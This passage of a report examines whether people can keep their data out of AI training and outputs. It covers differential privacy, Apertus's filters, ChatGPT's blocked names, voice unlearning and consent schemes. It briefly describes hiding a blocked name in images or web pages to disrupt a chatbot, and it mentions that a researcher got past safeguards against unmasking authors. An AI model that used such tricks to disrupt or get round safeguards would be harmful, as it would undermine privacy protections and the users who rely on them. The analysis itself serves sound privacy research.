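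A developer could have a language model read each document and judge whether it describes her, which would probably catch some of the nicknames and descriptions. But the model would have to read the whole dataset, because those documents don't contain her name. It would also need a file of facts about her, and a record of her face for the two photographs.

Hong and colleagues did this kind of matching by hand for the résumés in CommonPool, the image collection they audited. They accepted a match only if a public profile or news article had the same name and shared at least three other details with the résumé, such as a job title, a city or a graduation year. They confirmed 168 of 805 legible résumés. Some of the other people may have had no public profile, so these figures don't give an error rate. But a résumé contains far more identifying detail than a line in a table of race results, and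 many pages about Maron would not contain three details to match.

### Requests tied to an account, a site or a web address

Requests that identify a place instead of a person mostly avoid the matching problem. Meta's objection form covers the posts of one account, a robots.txt file covers one site, and the EDPB's proposed opt-out list would cover a person's details on particular sites. None of these would delete the opera singer, and they do little about copies elsewhere or what other people write.

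Hong and colleagues found that 20 of the 168 confirmed résumés appeared more than once across image-hosting sites. They also traced a military document showing a social security number to a social media account in the same person's name. The copy in CommonPool came from a different site, so deleting the post would not have removed the document from the collection.

Deleting an image from a website can also leave its caption in the dataset. When Hong and colleagues downloaded a sample of CommonPool in April 2025, 21.4% of the image links failed, but the captions were still in the table that CommonPool's makers distribute. If Maron's clinic took down her staff photograph, a caption with her name could remain in that table, and anyone could train on it.

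Asking the makers of a collection to remove data may not work either. Someone who found their medical records in LAION-5B, an older collection that overlaps with CommonPool, asked its makers to remove them. One of the makers replied that the website hosting the records was responsible, because the collection contained only links.

### Pattern filters and placeholders

In its scraping guidelines, the EDPB says developers should filter out personal data with a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers. A pattern filter can remove a number without identifying its owner, so it protects people who have never made a request. It works well for email addresses, which all have much the same structure, but less well for names and street addresses, which vary far more.

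Such filters miss some personal details and wrongly flag other text. Hong and colleagues ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines patterns with software for recognising names, over 12.8 million images and captions. It flagged names in 1.3 million captions and addresses in 370,000, but many of these were false alarms, and it mistook random strings of digits for identity or account numbers. It also misses personal details that fit no pattern, which is one reason Hong and colleagues treat their findings as a lower bound.

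Their clearest measurement of what a filter misses comes from 139 pictures of people that came with a full name and the person's religion, race or sexual orientation. The software that marks faces for blurring had marked none in 20 of them, or 14%. CommonPool's makers had reported that it finds about 90% of faces. Even at that rate, the software would leave a great many faces unblurred in a collection of billions of pictures.

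A developer can also replace names with placeholders, like the X in the Belgian newspaper's archive. The EDPB lists this as a possible safeguard "in some cases". If the developer replaces every name, it doesn't need to tell Maron from the singer. But people in the town could still recognise Maron from other details in a report.

The same method removes too much information about Anders Krol. A model trained on "[person] signed the hospital contract" can't learn from that sentence which minister was responsible. The developer could keep the names of public figures, but it would then have to decide who counts as one and recognise them in each document. If it replaced only the names of people who had asked, it would again have to search for Maron.

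### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, which limits the effect of any single record on a model, makes it unnecessary to find anyone. Formally, a training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Let D include the planning objection and D′ leave it out, and let S be the set of models that give out Maron's address. Under the formula, including the objection can multiply the chance that training produces such a model by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. If ε and δ were both zero, the objection would have no effect. Every record is therefore treated roughly as if its subject had opted out, without a request or a suppression list.

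The definition does not specify what counts as a record, which could be a stretch of text, a whole document or everything about one person. The same ε protects Maron much better if a record is everything about one person than if it is a stretch of text.

*VaultGemma* (2025) presents a Google model with 1 billion parameters, at the time the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. At each step, Google's software calculated how each piece of text would change the weights, capped the size of that change and added random noise to the total. It used batches of about 518,000 pieces so that the noise would hide the effect of any one piece but not the patterns they shared.

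Google guarantees ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Suppose a model trained without the planning objection has a one-in-a-million chance of outputting Maron's address. If the objection fits into one sequence, training on it can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, since e² is about 7.4. This is a strong guarantee for someone who appears in only one sequence.

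### Why the guarantee fades for people with many mentions

Suppose k sequences mention Maron and we remove them one at a time. Each removal can change the probability by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing all k can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε). The guarantee for the person is therefore kε. The table shows how this changes VaultGemma's guarantee.

| Sequences about the person | ε for the person | Largest increase in probability | Highest chance of giving out the address |
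|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times | 7.4 in a million |
| 3 | 6 | 403 times | 403 in a million |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 times | 2.2% |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million times | no limit |

The allowance δ also grows, to δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) for k sequences. With Google's numbers, it passes 1 at 13 sequences. No probability can be higher than 1, so the formula then allows any result, however unlikely the address was to begin with.

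Maron's few dozen pages are enough to use up the protection. Even one page might use up much of it, because Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and *VaultGemma* counts repeated sequences as separate records. For most sources, the sampling included fewer than three copies of a document. Krol has thousands of sequences, so ε would be in the thousands and the guarantee would be meaningless.

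This is a worst-case calculation, and a more careful one might give somewhat better numbers. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't show that the model has memorised anything. Google took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50, exactly or nearly. It detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every Gemma model trained in the ordinary way. Like other tests of recitation, this one would miss facts the model states in different words.

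It may even be useful that the guarantee fails for Krol, because facts repeated on thousands of pages are often the ones the public needs. Differential privacy lets a model learn those facts while suppressing details that appear once. In practice, VaultGemma lost much common knowledge too. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019.

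| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the same models by checking the factual claims in their writing. VaultGemma scored 43.2% on AI topics, against 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B, and 39.5% on science, against 50.4%. Privacy training probably does not explain the whole gap, because Google built VaultGemma with the data and methods of the older Gemma 2 series.

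A developer could repair the guarantee by treating everything about one person as a single record. The developer would then need to know which sequences concern Maron, which is the matching problem again, and many sequences would belong to several people's records.

### What Apertus does

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the training data and code as well as the weights. The model combines several less demanding methods instead of using differential privacy, as Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe in *Apertus*.

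The developers applied site opt-outs retroactively. They checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English-language sites and the million other sites that contributed the most text. If a file blocked AI crawlers, they removed the site's pages from every crawl back to 2013, including copies made before the site started blocking them. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. Site owners rather than Maron still made the decision, and sites without a readable file stayed in.

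The developers of Apertus removed only some kinds of personal data. EPFL's *Apertus* page says they filtered the training data "to remove personal data". According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, the software searched for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced them with placeholders. It did not search for names, telephone numbers or street addresses, so it would have left the planning objection unchanged. The developers also left mathematical text and code unfiltered, because the search patterns produce too many false alarms there.

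The third measure, known as the Goldfish loss, changes the training itself. Normally a model learns to predict every token in a text. The Goldfish loss skips about 2% of them, chosen based on the 50 preceding tokens, so it skips the same ones in every identical copy of a passage. A model reproducing the passage has to guess those tokens, and its output tends to diverge from the original.

To test this, the developers planted passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times. They then gave the model the start of a passage and measured how much of the next 500 tokens it reproduced. The overlap stayed at about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for books it had not seen. Of 10,672 passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more, all from widely copied works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. The web has many versions of these works with different line breaks. Line breaks affect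 which tokens the software skips, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another.

That weakness matters for Maron if several sites have reposted her details in different layouts. The method also works better for long passages than for short facts. If an address is ten tokens long and each token has a 2% chance of being skipped, the chance that training skips none of them is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The book test is therefore weak evidence of whether Apertus could give out an address.

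The developers also promised to regularly provide a file of hash values that reflects individuals' deletion requests, according to the use policy quoted in *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum. A hash value is a code computed from a piece of text, which lets a program recognise a name without the file spelling it out. Anyone who runs Apertus could use the file to filter its answers, and they advise downloading it every six months. But in July 2026 the official description of the larger model, Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, still said that no output filter was available.

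### Apertus 1.5

A new version, Apertus 1.5, came out on 14 July 2026, according to AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment of the model's public documentation. The new version can interpret pictures and sound as well as text. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus 1.5* that it keeps the earlier version's rules for site opt-outs and personal data in text, as well as the Goldfish loss.

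Opt-outs were harder to apply to pictures, because the developers could apply a site's opt-out only if the dataset recorded the page on which a picture had appeared. Some datasets record only the address of the server that stores the image file, and the developers noted that opt-out filtering was technically unavailable for those. If one of these datasets contained Maron's staff photograph, her clinic's robots.txt file would not have kept the photograph out of training.

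Leaving Maron out also doesn't stop a model from inventing things about her. When testers asked about things that don't exist, the new version's smaller model declined to answer 87% of the time, up from 27% for its predecessor. But it still gave false answers to about 72% of short factual questions about real subjects. Neither test covered private individuals, but the second result is not reassuring for Maron, a real person about whom the model would know little or nothing.

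The file of hash values has not appeared for this version either. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* page describes a different procedure, in which the developers add deletion requests to their data filters and publish new weights at least twice a year.

### Objections that arrive after training

Suppose Maron had discovered in October 2025 that Apertus could produce her address, and objected at once. The developers could have added her to their filters, but the next version was nine months away. An objection during that version's training might also have been too late, because the developers fixed the list of datasets before each stage began. Changing the list partway through a stage would have made the software repeat or skip other documents.

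Even the next version might not have been free of her data. The developers trained Apertus 1.5 by starting from the first version's weights and continuing with 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger one. Filtering Maron out of the new data would not remove what the first version had already learned. That much further training might well erase the address, but someone would have to test the model to find out. A promise to leave a person out of "the next model" is therefore much stronger if the developer trains that model from scratch.

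Differential privacy can't help someone who objects after a model has been trained, either. *VaultGemma* points out that if a developer applies differential privacy only when adapting a finished model, the model keeps whatever it memorised earlier.

Old weights also stay in use. Swiss AI strongly advises people to download the new version every six months, but it cannot delete the copies they already have. It collects an email address from everyone who downloads Apertus 1.5 from its official page, so it can tell them about an update. However, the licence allows them to pass the weights on to others, whom Swiss AI cannot contact.

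## Whether a system can be stopped from modeling a person when it is used

A developer that can't keep Ilse Maron out of its training data or weights can still filter its system's output. A filter can start protecting her within hours, but it has to recognise when an answer is about her, and the best-known attempt to do this by matching names went badly.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

Around the end of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not say "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes how the chatbot stopped partway through its answer, deleted what it had written and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response". Users soon found other names that had the same effect.

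Some of the names belonged to people with a known grievance. ChatGPT had falsely accused Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, of sexual harassment, and had cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had taken legal action after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been arrested for bribery. Guido Scorza, an Italian lawyer, regularly tests data-protection rules on himself. The reason was less obvious for the television presenter David Faber and for Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor who has lectured on the right to be forgotten. Zittrain said he had not asked OpenAI to exclude him, according to The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*.

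OpenAI did not comment on individual cases. It said that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name. It fixed that error within days, but the other names still stopped the chatbot in early December.

Nobody outside the company established which David Mayer the tool had flagged, or whether it had flagged a particular one. One candidate was a theatre professor in Manchester who had died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had used his name as an alias, which disrupted the professor's travel and payments for years. Another candidate was David Mayer de Rothschild, of the banking family, who said he had made no request.

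The error seemed to occur only in ChatGPT's web interface, according to Gadget Review's *ChatGPT’s Mysterious Name Block Raises Censorship Concerns*. That suggests a simple rule outside the model's weights ended the conversation when a particular string of letters appeared. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reports that OpenAI had apparently responded to one man's deletion request by blocklisting his name, and expresses doubt that a company could keep doing this as requests grow.

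Such a rule can't distinguish between people with the same name. If OpenAI blocked "Ilse Maron" for one woman, the chatbot also couldn't discuss a retired opera singer with the same name, and neither woman could use it to correct her own CV. The block removes true information along with the false. Turley complained that academics could be falsely named and then "effectively erased by the program after the error was raised".

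A blocked name can also stop a chatbot from processing pages that have little to do with the person. TechRound reports that researchers disrupted ChatGPT by putting a blocked name in hard-to-read text in an image, and that someone could use the same trick on web pages. A company that didn't want chatbots to summarise its terms of service could hide "Jonathan Turley" in them. Zoeller (2024), in *The Curious Case of David Mayer, the man ChatGPT cannot name*, warned that people could use the block to cause harm. If Anders Krol's name were blocked, a question about the company that sold the hospital equipment might fail because news reports on it mention him.

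A narrower filter would block only certain combinations, such as Maron's name with a street address. The chatbot could still discuss the opera singer's career and correct a CV that omits the address. Such a filter is harder to build, because a user can ask for the address in another language, one letter at a time or as walking directions from her clinic. A developer could have a second model check whether each answer reveals where she lives, but this would take extra computation, and the second model would sometimes block harmless answers or miss ones that reveal her address.

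### What developers do with a request now

People can use a form to ask OpenAI to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's responses, even if they don't have an account. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, they must supply the details that appeared, links to the chats containing them, precise reasons for removal and proof of identity, such as a government-issued ID.

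The company then weighs the person's role in public life, the accuracy, age and sensitivity of the information, where it came from, its effect on the person and the public's interest in it. European courts require search engines to weigh similar factors. Maron's address should be an easy case. The café bankruptcy is a little less certain, because OpenAI also considers whether information helps users assess "professional services and expertise", though users can learn almost nothing about a physiotherapist's skill from a failed café. OpenAI would very likely refuse Krol's request about the hospital inquiry. Someone who complains of a falsehood has to send evidence, because OpenAI says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts.

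Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says it does not link personal data in its training material to specific individuals, and that this limits its ability to find one person's data there. It asks people to send the response that concerns them, with details such as the prompt or a screenshot. Google lets people request a correction through its help centre or a menu below an answer from its chatbot, Gemini.

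These procedures work best for someone who has already seen a troubling answer. Maron would have to question each chatbot about herself, probably several times because the answers vary. She would never see what the chatbots told her former patient. She would also have to identify herself to companies that may hold very little about her. OpenAI keeps a record of each erasure request to verify that it complied, according to its *Europe privacy policy*.

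OpenAI promises on its help page that a successful request will keep the data out of ChatGPT's responses, but doesn't say whether it uses a filter, changes the model or does both. Its privacy policy says only that the company considers requests about inaccurate output in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

It is hard to tell how often people succeed. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 751,976 deletion requests from users around the world in 2024 and says the company completed 98% of them at least in part. But most of these requests seem to concern data in users' own accounts, and there is no separate figure for removal from ChatGPT's responses. Maron can therefore infer very little about her chances from the 98% figure.

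### Copying a voice from three seconds of speech

A voice generator could imitate Maron even if her recordings were left out of its training data, because current generators can copy a voice from a three-second sample, which a user could take from her voicemail greeting. Similarly, an image generator that works from an uploaded photograph could depict her even if her photographs were left out of training.

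Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, tried to stop a voice generator from imitating particular people. They trained a model, VoiceBox, on about 50,000 hours of English speech from some 7,000 speakers, then randomly picked ten of those speakers whose voices it should no longer reproduce. They had an average of about 20 minutes of speech from each of the ten and set aside roughly five minutes for testing.

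The researchers measured imitation by giving the model a three-second sample of a speaker's voice and a text to read, then using voice-recognition software to score how closely the result resembled the speaker. Two real recordings of the same person scored 0.66 on average, and recordings of two different people scored 0.09.

When the original model gets a text without a voice sample, it reads the text in a voice that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers trained a copy of the model to do the same whenever it received a sample from one of the ten speakers, and continued the ordinary training for everyone else. The randomness matters because if the model always changed a voice in the same way, such as by raising its pitch, a user could reverse the change.

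The table compares this method with retraining and two standard unlearning methods. The word error rate is the share of words that speech-recognition software got wrong when it transcribed the result. The "other people" were not in the training data.

| Model | Similarity, ten speakers | Similarity, other people | Word error rate, ten speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
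| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% |
| Pushing outputs away from the original model's | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

Retraining without the ten speakers exactly meets the formal definition of unlearning, but it hardly reduced the model's imitation of them. The model had learned to copy voices in general, so it could copy theirs without training on them. Gradient ascent made the model worse at copying every speaker's voice. The fourth model mostly produced unintelligible noise when given samples of the ten speakers.

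With the new method, the model stopped copying the ten speakers and still copied other people almost as well as before. The ratings from 25 listeners were consistent with the software's measurements. On a similarity scale from 1 to 5, the listeners rated the original model's imitations of the ten speakers 4.44 and the changed model's 1.28.

The method also affected people with similar voices less than a name filter affects namesakes. For people who sounded somewhat like one of the ten, similarity fell only from 0.637 to 0.622. The method worked even for a speaker who had never been in the training data, whose similarity score fell from 0.678 to 0.186. Maron could therefore ask for this protection without showing that the developer had trained on her voice.

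However, she would have to give the developer recordings of herself. The experiment covered only ten people at a time and used up to 145,000 further training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original training. A company with thousands of requests would have to handle them in large batches, and results for ten speakers are limited evidence that this would work.

"Unlearning" is an odd name for this, because the changed model treats ten voices differently from all others, so its weights must hold enough information to distinguish them. For the speaker who was never in the training data, the developer would be adding information about that speaker to a model that previously had none.

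### Recognising people in order to protect them

A filter outside the weights has the same problem. It must compare each new picture or recording with a template, a set of numbers computed from a person's face or voice. YouTube uses templates to find AI-generated imitations in uploaded videos.

YouTube's likeness detection tool started in October 2025 with well-known creators, according to TechRadar's *YouTube is rolling out its industry-first likeness detection tool*. YouTube then tried it with politicians and journalists (Axios, *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026). In April 2026 it opened the tool to entertainers, whether or not they had a channel (YouTube, *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026), and it later began extending it to every channel owner over 18.

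People who enrol send YouTube a government-issued ID and a short video of their face. YouTube says it builds a template from this video and the person's own uploads, then searches newly uploaded videos for the same face. The person reviews the matches and can ask YouTube to remove a video, but YouTube may refuse, for example because the video is satire. It searches only for faces, though it said it was working to add voices in 2026.

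To find the people who enrolled, the software has to scan the faces of everyone else in a video, including children. YouTube says it discards those scans immediately and cannot use them to identify anyone who hasn't signed up. Its legal basis for scanning is consent for enrolled people and legitimate interest for everyone else. YouTube keeps an enrolled person's template, name and face video for up to three years after they last signed in, unless they withdraw earlier.

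Someone who dislikes face recognition therefore has to submit to it to get this protection. Maron would also have to open a channel, and the tool would act only after somebody had made and uploaded the video.

A generator could run the same comparison earlier and refuse to animate a photograph that matches a protected face. False matches would become a bigger problem as the list of protected faces grew. If the software confuses two different people once in a million comparisons, a stranger's photograph has about a 0.1% chance of matching someone on a list of 1,000 people. The chance rises to about 10% with 100,000 people and about 63% with a million. A false match on YouTube adds an irrelevant video to somebody's review list, but in a generator it would stop people from using pictures of themselves.

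### What happened to Sora's consent rules

If a system imitates only people who have agreed, its developer needs to keep templates only of them. Software can often tell that a photograph shows a real person without knowing who it is, so people who refuse wouldn't need to register.

OpenAI built part of its video app Sora around consent of this kind. According to iAfrica, users could scan their faces, generate realistic videos of themselves and let others use their likeness. OpenAI called these likenesses "cameos", and renamed them "characters" after a company called Cameo won a legal challenge.

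OpenAI later also let users make videos from photographs of family and friends. Users had to declare that the people pictured had consented, according to *Creating with Sora safely*. OpenAI limited these videos more strictly than characters, restricted pictures of children further, and always added a watermark.

The two arrangements offer very different protection, because with a face scan the person in the video consents, while with a declaration the uploader only vouches for the photograph, so Maron's former patient could lie about Maron's staff photograph. The stricter limits might still have blocked an obscene video, but probably not one in which Maron appeared to recommend a massage oil. OpenAI had an understandable reason for the change, since a firm ban on depicting anyone who hadn't enrolled would also prevent a family from animating a picture of a dead grandfather.

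On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the Sora app, which had "raised alarms in Hollywood and elsewhere" (AP, 2026). The company wanted to simplify its range of products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). It planned to end access through the app and website on 26 April, and through the programming interface that other companies' software uses on 24 September (*OpenAI Exits Video Generation*).

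The closure shows how little protection people get from one company's consent system, because a choice they recorded in Sora did not bind any other video generator. The closure is not evidence that the consent rules had failed.

### Facts that come from a search

A chatbot can also look Maron up on the web. OpenAI says that personal information can appear in ChatGPT's answers this way, and that a successful removal request does not affect external websites or search engines. She would have to contact those separately.

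Delisting the café report from searches for Maron's name would not be enough, because a chatbot often writes its own search queries. If a user asks why a café in the town closed, the chatbot might search for the café, open the newspaper report and mention Maron by name. The developer therefore has to apply her request to what its own system reads or writes, whether or not the search engine has granted it.

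If the system skips every page that names Maron, it loses the race results of hundreds of other runners. Filtering the finished answer loses less information and also covers anything that came from the model's weights. Filtering answers works less well for AI agents, which can use a fact without displaying it. An agent told to send Maron a parcel could find her address and type it into a courier's order form, and the user might see only a confirmation. The filter would have to check the agent's actions as well as its answers.

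Users also supply their own documents. Google notes that Gemini processes personal data about other people when a user asks it, for example, to summarise an email from a named contact. If Maron's opt-out applied to these documents, her patients couldn't ask Gemini when their next appointment with her was. Exempting users' own documents would solve that, but it would also exempt a file of notes her former patient had compiled about her.

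### Guesses from text that a user supplies

A model can also estimate Maron's age, job or home region from a few paragraphs she has written. Deleting earlier data about her doesn't remove this ability, because the model learned it from other people's writing.

It can sometimes also identify the writer. In the most favourable test by Lermen and colleagues, AI agents correctly named about two thirds of the people behind a set of online profiles, and 90% of the names they gave were right. The agents did less well in other tests. The people in the best test were probably easier to find than someone trying to hide, because they had openly linked their accounts to their real identities before the researchers removed the links. The researchers also think the agents mostly use clues that a skilled investigator would notice, but an investigator needs hours, which were rarely worth spending on one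 person.

An opt-out tied to Maron's name helps her only a little here. If she writes about her debts on a forum under a pseudonym, nothing in the post matches a suppression list. A filter could stop the chatbot from naming her, but the system would already have identified her, and describing her as "a physiotherapist at this clinic" would reveal almost as much to the user.

As with home addresses, a general rule would protect her better. A developer could train its models to refuse to unmask any anonymous private individual. The rule would hinder some legitimate work, such as a moderator checking whether a banned user has returned under another name. It would also be imperfect, since Lermen and colleagues report that an earlier researcher got past such safeguards.

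### Models that other people run

Most of these controls are part of the developer's service, so they don't come with the weights. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's name filter and connect it to any search tool. Apertus's promised filter file, for example, would protect people only if an operator chose to check their details against it.

| Control | Effect on a downloaded model run by someone else |
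|---|---|
| Name blocks and other output filters | None, unless the operator adds them |
| Removal request to the developer | None on existing copies |
| Consent or template check on uploads | None, unless the operator adds one |
| Limits on web search | None, because the operator chooses the search tool |
| Refusal trained into the weights | Works at first, but further training may undo it |
| Detection on a video platform | Works for videos posted there, whichever model made them |

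Kim and colleagues hope their method will let developers release voice models they now keep closed for fear of misuse. The refusal is in the weights, so downloaded copies would include it. But unlearned information about people has often returned when researchers trained text models further, and a hostile user could try the same with a voice model.

Detection on a platform and laws against publishing unauthorised replicas don't depend on the generator. They can help Maron if her former patient posts a fake video of her, but not if he makes one at home and sends it privately to her employer, or if he uses a downloaded model to find out where she lives.

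## What opt-outs would cost in knowledge and ability

An opt-out that works makes a model less useful to its other users. The model could lose general ability, such as reasoning, coding and command of language, or knowledge of particular people and events. A model trained without pages about Anders Krol can still learn grammar and arithmetic from other pages, but not who signed the hospital contract.

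### Training without the websites that opted out

The closest experiment to a mass opt-out concerns websites rather than people. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One model was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. For another, they removed every site whose robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the collection by 8%. For one more, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut about another 4%.

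The researchers detected no effect of the filtering on general ability. On ten tests of school knowledge, common sense and language, the unfiltered model averaged 42.5%, the filtered one 42.8% and the one without news publishers 42.6%. Both filtered models were somewhat worse on facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting claims altered to mislead them.

The loss was a little larger for specialist knowledge. The researchers took a filtered model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the blocked medical sites, such as WebMD. Including those sites raised its score from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5% to 46.9% on health and science claims. Including the blocked news sites made no consistent difference.

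None of the tests involved writing code, and the models are too small to show much about harder reasoning or to measure the loss of detailed facts. Fan and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on New York Times articles. The unfiltered model got 28.9% right and the filtered one 27.5%, when guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o, a far larger model, got 89.8%. They conclude that filtering reduced the model's specific knowledge, which is plausible, but the 14-question gap between the filtered and unfiltered models could easily be chance.

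Private people's opt-outs would probably reduce a model's ability less than the experiment suggests, because Ilse Maron's few dozen pages are a far smaller loss than 8% of the text. But they would probably remove more knowledge than it suggests. When a newspaper blocks crawlers, other sites still carry much of what it reported. The share of documents that had a long passage in common with the New York Times fell by only a quarter after filtering, largely because other sites had republished its articles. A person-level opt-out is supposed to cover such copies too, so if it worked, the model couldn't learn the same information from another site.

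Large sites and reputable news sites are also more likely to opt out. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an audit in which 26.5% of the 2,000 largest domains in AI training collections restricted crawlers, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. It also cites a finding that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, while 9.1% of misinformation sites did. People with a lot of coverage may likewise be more likely to opt out, since they have more reason to do so and more staff to send the request.

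How a developer treats doubtful cases can matter more than how many requests it receives. For one collection of web pages with pictures, Xu and colleagues calculated that the new Apertus model would lose about 2% of the material if sites known to have opted out were removed. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt files they had on record would have removed about 96%. A rule that left out every person unless the developer could confirm that they were a public figure might cause a similarly large loss.

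### Training without names

In a more extreme experiment, reported in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced nearly all the names of people, places, companies, products and events in the training text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". They trained small models from scratch on this text and compared them with otherwise identical models trained on the original text. The table gives average scores for a 1.7-billion-parameter model at different levels of masking.

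| Share of detected names masked | Facts from memory | Facts when given a relevant text | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 43.1% | 55.6% |
| Half | 20.9% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| Three quarters | 9.0% | 47.3% | 58.4% |
| All | 2.9% | 48.1% | 60.8% |

The masked model could recall almost nothing about named things, but it got better at using a text it was given. On a standard set of language tests, a masked model with about a billion parameters averaged 65.8%, compared with 64.4% for an otherwise identical unmasked model.

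This is the best evidence that a model can learn to use language and draw conclusions without learning who people are. A person-level opt-out would not go nearly this far, since it would not cover places or companies. But the largest of these models had 3 billion parameters, and none was trained on more than 20 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what a commercial model trains on. Cohen and colleagues also trained each model further on every test before scoring it. They leave open whether the effects would persist with trillions of tokens.

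Their tests did not cover coding either. Programs seldom depend on facts about named people, so masking names should do little harm to coding ability. Deleting whole files could do more harm, because programmers often put their names at the top of the code they publish. If the author of widely used software opted out, a crude filter might remove every copy of it.

### How recall depends on the number of documents

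How well a model recalls a fact depends heavily on how many of its training documents contain it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took questions such as where Dante was born and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase.

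To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model on the web collection C4, then trained it again without the documents relevant to a few hundred questions. The retrained model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the full collection, and about as badly as before on questions that had only a few.

Deleting those documents removed about 30% of C4. Well-known people and places appear together on a great many pages, most of which are mainly about something else. A developer that deleted every page naming an opted-out celebrity could therefore damage a model's general ability by leaving too little text to train on. Masking the name instead would avoid this.

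Newer work finds a similar pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the average quality of the references roughly followed

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ again maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If a topic loses half its documents, a score of 0.50 falls only to about 0.47. If it loses nine tenths of them, the score falls to about 0.39, roughly the same drop as from halving the size of the model. So losing a few pages about a well-covered subject hardly matters, but the loss is serious when an opt-out removes nearly all the pages about it.

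The formula explains about 60% of the variation, and it describes references, which may behave differently from facts about people. *LMEnt* (2025), which counts mentions of people and things in training data, also finds that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns. When a fact first appears in training may matter too.

Web search can make up for much of this. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, a smaller model with search did substantially better on short factual questions than a larger one without it. The report adds that a model's own knowledge helps it write good search queries. A model that had learned nothing about Krol might not search for his name when someone asked about the hospital equipment. If his opt-out also covered search results, looking him up wouldn't help.

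### An illustration with a million people

Some people account for far more of the text than others, so the number of opt-outs is a poor guide to what a model loses. Zipf's law, a pattern that often fits word frequencies and similar data, makes this easy to calculate. Under its simplest form, the second most mentioned person has half as many mentions as the first, the third has a third as many, and so on. The person at rank k among a million people then has this share of all mentions:

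share = (1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000).

The sum in the denominator is about 14.39. The table is an illustration, since nobody has measured these shares for people in a real training set.

| Who opts out | Number of people | Mentions lost |
|---|---|---|
| The most mentioned person | 1 | 6.9% |
| The 1,000 most mentioned people | 1,000 | 52% |
| A random 1% of everyone | 10,000 | About 1% on average |
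| The less mentioned half | 500,000 | 4.8% |

If half a million obscure people opted out, a model could lose less knowledge than if the single most famous person did. When a random 1% of people opt out, the loss is usually a little below average, because the average includes the rare cases in which someone very famous is among them.

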